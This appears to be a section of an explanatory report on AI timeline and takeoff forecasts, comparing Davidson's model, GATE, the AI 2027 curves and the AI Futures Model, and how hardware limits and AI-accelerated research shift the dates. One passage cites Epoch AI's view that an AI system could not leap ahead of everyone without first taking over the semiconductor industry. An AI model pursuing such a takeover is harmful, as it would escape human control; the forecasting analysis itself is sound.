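The example assumes that twice as many AI researchers get twice as much done. If they share a fixed supply of experiments, doubling efficiency less than doubles research effort, and the condition becomes harder to meet. The dispute about how well labour can replace compute affects the models through this assumption.

### Davidson's takeoff model and GATE

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, from 2023, extended Cotra's biological anchors to include AI speeding up AI research. Epoch AI later used a similar method in a model called GATE. Both start with a brain-based estimate of the effective compute that AGI needs. They then divide research on AI software and hardware into many tasks and assume that AI can do more of them as effective compute grows. An important input is how much more effective compute AI needs to do all of the tasks than to do 20% of them.

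At each step, the share of automated tasks, the compute for running AI workers and the compute for experiments determine how much research gets done. Research raises algorithmic efficiency. Multiplying that efficiency by training compute gives effective compute, and the cycle repeats. Chips and spending therefore affect the cycle in three ways, by supplying compute for training, experiments and AI workers.

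With Davidson's own settings, the model gave 2040 for AGI. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), compute and algorithms have both improved faster than he expected, and updating those inputs moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE's median settings give 2034. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a public version of Davidson's model, with results for 10,000 random combinations of settings. A second set of runs uses more aggressive assumptions about how much compute full automation requires, which nobody can measure directly.

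A simple calculation shows how a hardware slowdown affects these models. Suppose that going from 20% to 100% automation takes a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute, and that algorithms improve 3× a year without AI's help. The table gives the number of years this increase would take. In the last two columns, AI makes algorithmic progress two and five times as fast on a log scale, so algorithms improve 9× and 243× a year.

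| | No help from AI | Algorithms improve twice as fast | Algorithms improve five times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trends continue | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Chips stop improving, spending keeps growing | 4.0 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Chips keep improving, spending stays flat | 6.2 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| Chips stop improving, spending stays flat | 8.4 | 4.2 | 1.7 |

If spending keeps growing, frozen chip prices cause a delay of seven months without an AI speedup, three months with a twofold speedup and one month with a fivefold speedup. The bottom right corner of the table is the least plausible part because it requires AI to speed up research fivefold while experiment compute doesn't grow at all. If Epoch AI's elasticity of 0.7 is right, fivefold is the most that any amount of AI labour could achieve.

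### Loops through chip design and chip production

AI could also help design better chips or build more of them. These two feedback loops would ease the limit on computing power, but they work more slowly than the software loop.

A better algorithm can run on every existing chip as soon as it's ready, while a better chip helps only after a factory has made it and a data centre has installed it. If purchases of computing grow 2.5× a year, about 60% of the installed stock is less than a year old, so a design that doubled the speed of new chips would raise total computing power by 60% in its first year. If spending were flat and companies kept chips for five years, the increase would be only 20%.

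AI systems that design chips would also have limited scope to make them faster, because denser transistors have added more speed than better design has. Raising density requires new manufacturing processes, which take years to develop. AI might shorten that time, but engineers would still have to make test wafers and wait for the results.

Chip production can grow even if chips stop improving. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* considers software that is as useful per operation as a human brain. It assumes that the brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and that a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so running the equivalent of one human worker for a year costs about $79,000. Even if that price never fell, an economy that put about 45% of its output into new computing hardware would grow more than 30% a year. Chips have become much cheaper since. At the average price at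 the end of 2025, with 40% utilization and a five-year life, the hardware for a year's work would cost about $5,600.

Moore's Law could therefore end completely without stopping this loop, once AI workers are good enough. But the factories would take years to build. Epoch AI concludes that if compute is the main bottleneck, an AI system couldn't suddenly leap ahead of everyone else without first taking over the semiconductor industry. The group puts the chance of such a leap below 20%.

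Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the AI Futures Model, gives the chip loops more weight. The model covers only software research, so he adjusts its output by hand. He raised the probability of reaching superintelligence within three years of fully automated coding from 43% to 60%, partly because AI might also automate hardware research and production. He accepts that hardware has longer lead times but thinks even a year might be enough for a substantial effect.

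### The curves behind AI 2027

The best-known forecast in which AI speeds up AI research is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027. One of the timeline models behind the scenario extended the trend in METR's time horizons to the point at which AI could replace programmers, then moved that date earlier to account for AI speeding up research.

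The forecasters gave about equal weight to an exponential curve, where every doubling of the horizon takes the same time, and a "superexponential" curve, where each doubling takes less time than the last. The superexponential curve reaches an infinite horizon at a fixed date. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into five years.

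The choice of curve affects the forecast more than most of the other inputs. One forecaster thought a horizon of 1.5 months would be enough to replace programmers, while another required ten years. These thresholds are about 10 and 16 doublings from 15 minutes, the horizon they used for the present.

| Threshold | Every doubling takes 6 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 5.0 years | 3.3 years |
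| 10 years | 8.1 years | 4.1 years |

The stricter threshold adds more than three years to the forecast on the exponential curve, but ten months on the other curve. Almost any definition of a good enough programmer therefore gives an early date on that second curve.

A computational physicist who studied the model's code in 2025 made this his main complaint. He fitted two upward-bending curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable parameters. Both matched the data closely, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. The data weren't enough to determine which was right, so the forecast depended on the forecasters' prior belief in a particular curve shape. He also objected that the model gave the starting horizon no uncertainty, although METR's measurements had wide error bars, and that parts of the write-up didn't match the code.

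Lifland checked the critique for errors before it was published, agreed with some of it and changed the write-up. He and his colleagues still defend the upward bend. They argue that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, a point that an exponential curve never reaches. That is a reason to expect a bend at some point, but it doesn't establish when the bend would begin.

### The AI Futures Model

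In December 2025 the group replaced its models with a single one, the AI Futures Model, which put the automation of coding three to five years later. With Lifland's median settings, the date for a "superhuman coder" moved from January 2027 to December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides the five years as follows:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated | about 2 years |
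| New estimates of other inputs, mostly for time horizons | about 1 year |
| Slower growth of computing and staff | about 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power | about 1 year |

Mistakes in the old model explain much of the two years in the first row. The model assumed that ideas never get harder to find, so an AI that doubled the pace of research would double the growth rate forever. A bug also overstated the contribution of AI systems that were only part of the way to automating coding.

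The new model has three stages. The first ends with an automated coder, which can replace a company's whole programming staff. The second ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which makes human researchers obsolete as well, and the third leads to superintelligence. To calculate how much effective compute an automated coder needs, the model expresses METR's trend in terms of effective compute instead of dates and extends it to the required horizon. The share of coding that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve and reaches 100% at that amount of effective compute.

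Research effort is the product of two things:

*research effort = research taste × experiment throughput*

Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The model assumes that the best researcher in a thousand gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median one. It calculates experiment throughput from coding labour and computing power, using the formula with a constant elasticity of substitution. At the median setting the elasticity is 0.87, so labour and compute can replace each other fairly well but not without limit.

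These formulas explain why partial automation has a small effect. Suppose AI can do 90% of coding tasks in unlimited quantity. Programmers can then concentrate on the other 10%, which gives the company the equivalent of 32 times as much coding labour. Adding programmers in parallel has diminishing returns, so the effective increase in the model is only 5.6 times. Experiments also need chips, so if coding and compute have equal weights, experiment throughput rises by a factor of 2.2. Automating half the tasks would raise it by a factor of 1.3.

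Once AI does all the research in the model, progress on a fixed stock of chips depends on whether AI's research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. At the median settings, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency makes ideas 2^0.315 times as hard to find but improves taste by a factor of only 2^0.248. Each doubling in the pace of research therefore takes about 20% longer than the one before. If the first took six months, five would take 45 months in total. In the *AI 2027* model, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last, so the same five would take 17 months.

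In the median case, progress would slow down without new chips, but in 38% of simulations it speeds up through better research taste alone. The estimate of how quickly taste improves is based on how fast AI systems had passed through the human range on other measures. This is indirect evidence for a setting that determines whether progress speeds up or slows down.

Experiments with the interactive version suggest that slower growth in computing could add more than a year to the time between the automated coder and superintelligence. One reader found that making time horizons grow exponentially with effective compute delayed the automated coder and also lengthened this later period from 2.7 years to over four. One of the developers then changed a different setting to delay the coder to about 2040, and the period again lasted just over four years. He attributed most of the difference to computing,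 which grows more slowly in the model's later years, but noted that the curve for coding automation might account for part of it.

### How the forecasts moved in 2026

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much later, but it has since moved them earlier again. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

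By August the group had found two ways to set the requirement without time horizons, one based on company revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred coding uplift in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2×, that the part above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponded to 20×. On these estimates, the part above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

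All three methods gave similar dates. This is mildly reassuring because it means the forecast no longer relies on METR's tasks alone, although the same people chose the settings for each method. The forecasters' overall medians still differed, with Kokotajlo's at November 2027, Brendan Halstead's at January 2029 and Lifland's at January 2030. They also estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, up from the 65% that Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in February in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

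METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November, led to a much larger change. The study estimated a 1.9-fold speedup, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as "confident" that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

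Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the forecast chance of a speedup that large by November had been below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings. The group now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Its members give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

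Lifland and colleagues got a new date from the old model by keeping only the simulations that matched the 1.7× figure. The median date for a superhuman researcher in those simulations was February 2027. This method is weak because a model that gave the current figure such a low probability may have errors that selecting the matching simulations can't correct. The group also tried simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Most of these extend trends that are about a year old or rely on employees' estimates of their own productivity.

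The 1.7× figure is also uncertain. METR thought the true acceleration might be anywhere from 1.3× to 3×. At 1.3×, with the same 80% share, AI's contribution would be only 1.24×. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15× to 1.3× for 2026, a range that includes this lower figure. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. It saw no major bottleneck in computing, algorithms or data for the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's researchers disagreed on some points. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to say how much.

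If the 1.7× figure is right, better chips matter less. At the industry's usual rates, effective compute grows 1.18 orders of magnitude a year, of which training compute supplies 0.70. Progress 1.7 times as fast would be 2.0 orders of magnitude a year. If training compute kept growing at its usual rate, algorithms would have to supply the other 1.3, improving 20× a year instead of 3×. Frozen chip prices would then cut growth by 9% rather than 15%, and delay a thousandfold gain in effective compute by less than two months rather than five.

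The calculation applies industry averages to one company and assumes that AI's contribution doesn't depend on getting more chips. METR's finding doesn't test that assumption, because Anthropic's computing power was growing quickly throughout. Nobody has yet seen how well AI researchers do when their supply of chips stops growing.

### Forecasts that state no mechanism

Surveys and prediction platforms collect dates without requiring anyone to explain them, so they can't show what a hardware slowdown would do. They do show how much depends on the question. The largest survey of AI researchers, run by AI Impacts in 2023, asked about two milestones:

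- High-level machine intelligence, when machines working without help can outperform people at every task. The median answer was 2047.
- Full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work in every occupation. The median was 2116.

A machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job, so most of the 69-year gap between the answers has to come from slow adoption or inconsistent thinking. Sarma and colleagues report that rephrasing a survey question could shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, even with the same definition. The survey behind these medians also predates most of the evidence that AI speeds up its own development.

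Metaculus, a platform that combines its users' predictions, has separate questions for a weaker and a stronger form of AGI. According to Sarma and colleagues, the expected wait fell from about 50 years to about five, counted from 2025, even when the definition included robotics. A combination of forecasts from Metaculus and the betting site Manifold, cited in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, gave even odds of AGI by 2030. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters doubted that economic growth would explode this century, but they were asked about AI's effects rather than its abilities, so their doubts are consistent with AGI by 2030.

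### How much of the disagreement is about hardware

The AI Futures Model gives the clearest breakdown, because its authors have changed one assumption at a time.

| Difference in assumptions | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Slower growth of computing and staff | about 1 year |
| Whether experiments need computing power | about 1 year |
| How much AI speeds up research before coding is automated | about 2 years |
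| Whether time horizons grow exponentially or faster | 5 years, with Kokotajlo's settings |
| Every task or every occupation, in the survey of researchers | 69 years |

By this measure, hardware accounts for at most two years of the forecast's five-year shift in December 2025. Hardware matters more in other models. The spending slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues studied delays AI reaching a month-long time horizon by four years, but their model does not include AI researchers that could make up for the missing chips. Davidson's date moved by roughly a decade when others updated his figures for compute and algorithms, though the algorithm figures account for some of that shift.

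Different definitions explain the largest gaps between forecasts, such as the one between 2030 and 2116, but not the disagreements among people who forecast the same milestone. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model and data, yet in August their median forecasts for the automated coder were still more than two years apart.

How much hardware matters also depends on how strongly AI speeds up AI research. Kokotajlo's August forecast gave a 90% chance of an automated coder by April 2030, before most of the expected limits on money, power and chips would take full effect, while Lifland's reached 90% only in October 2070. The AI Futures Project explains that growth in computing and staff slows over time in its model, so the probability left after the early years is spread over a very long period. In those late scenarios, AI hasn't sped up research enough to make up for slower growth in computing,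 and decades of better chips could still change the date a lot.
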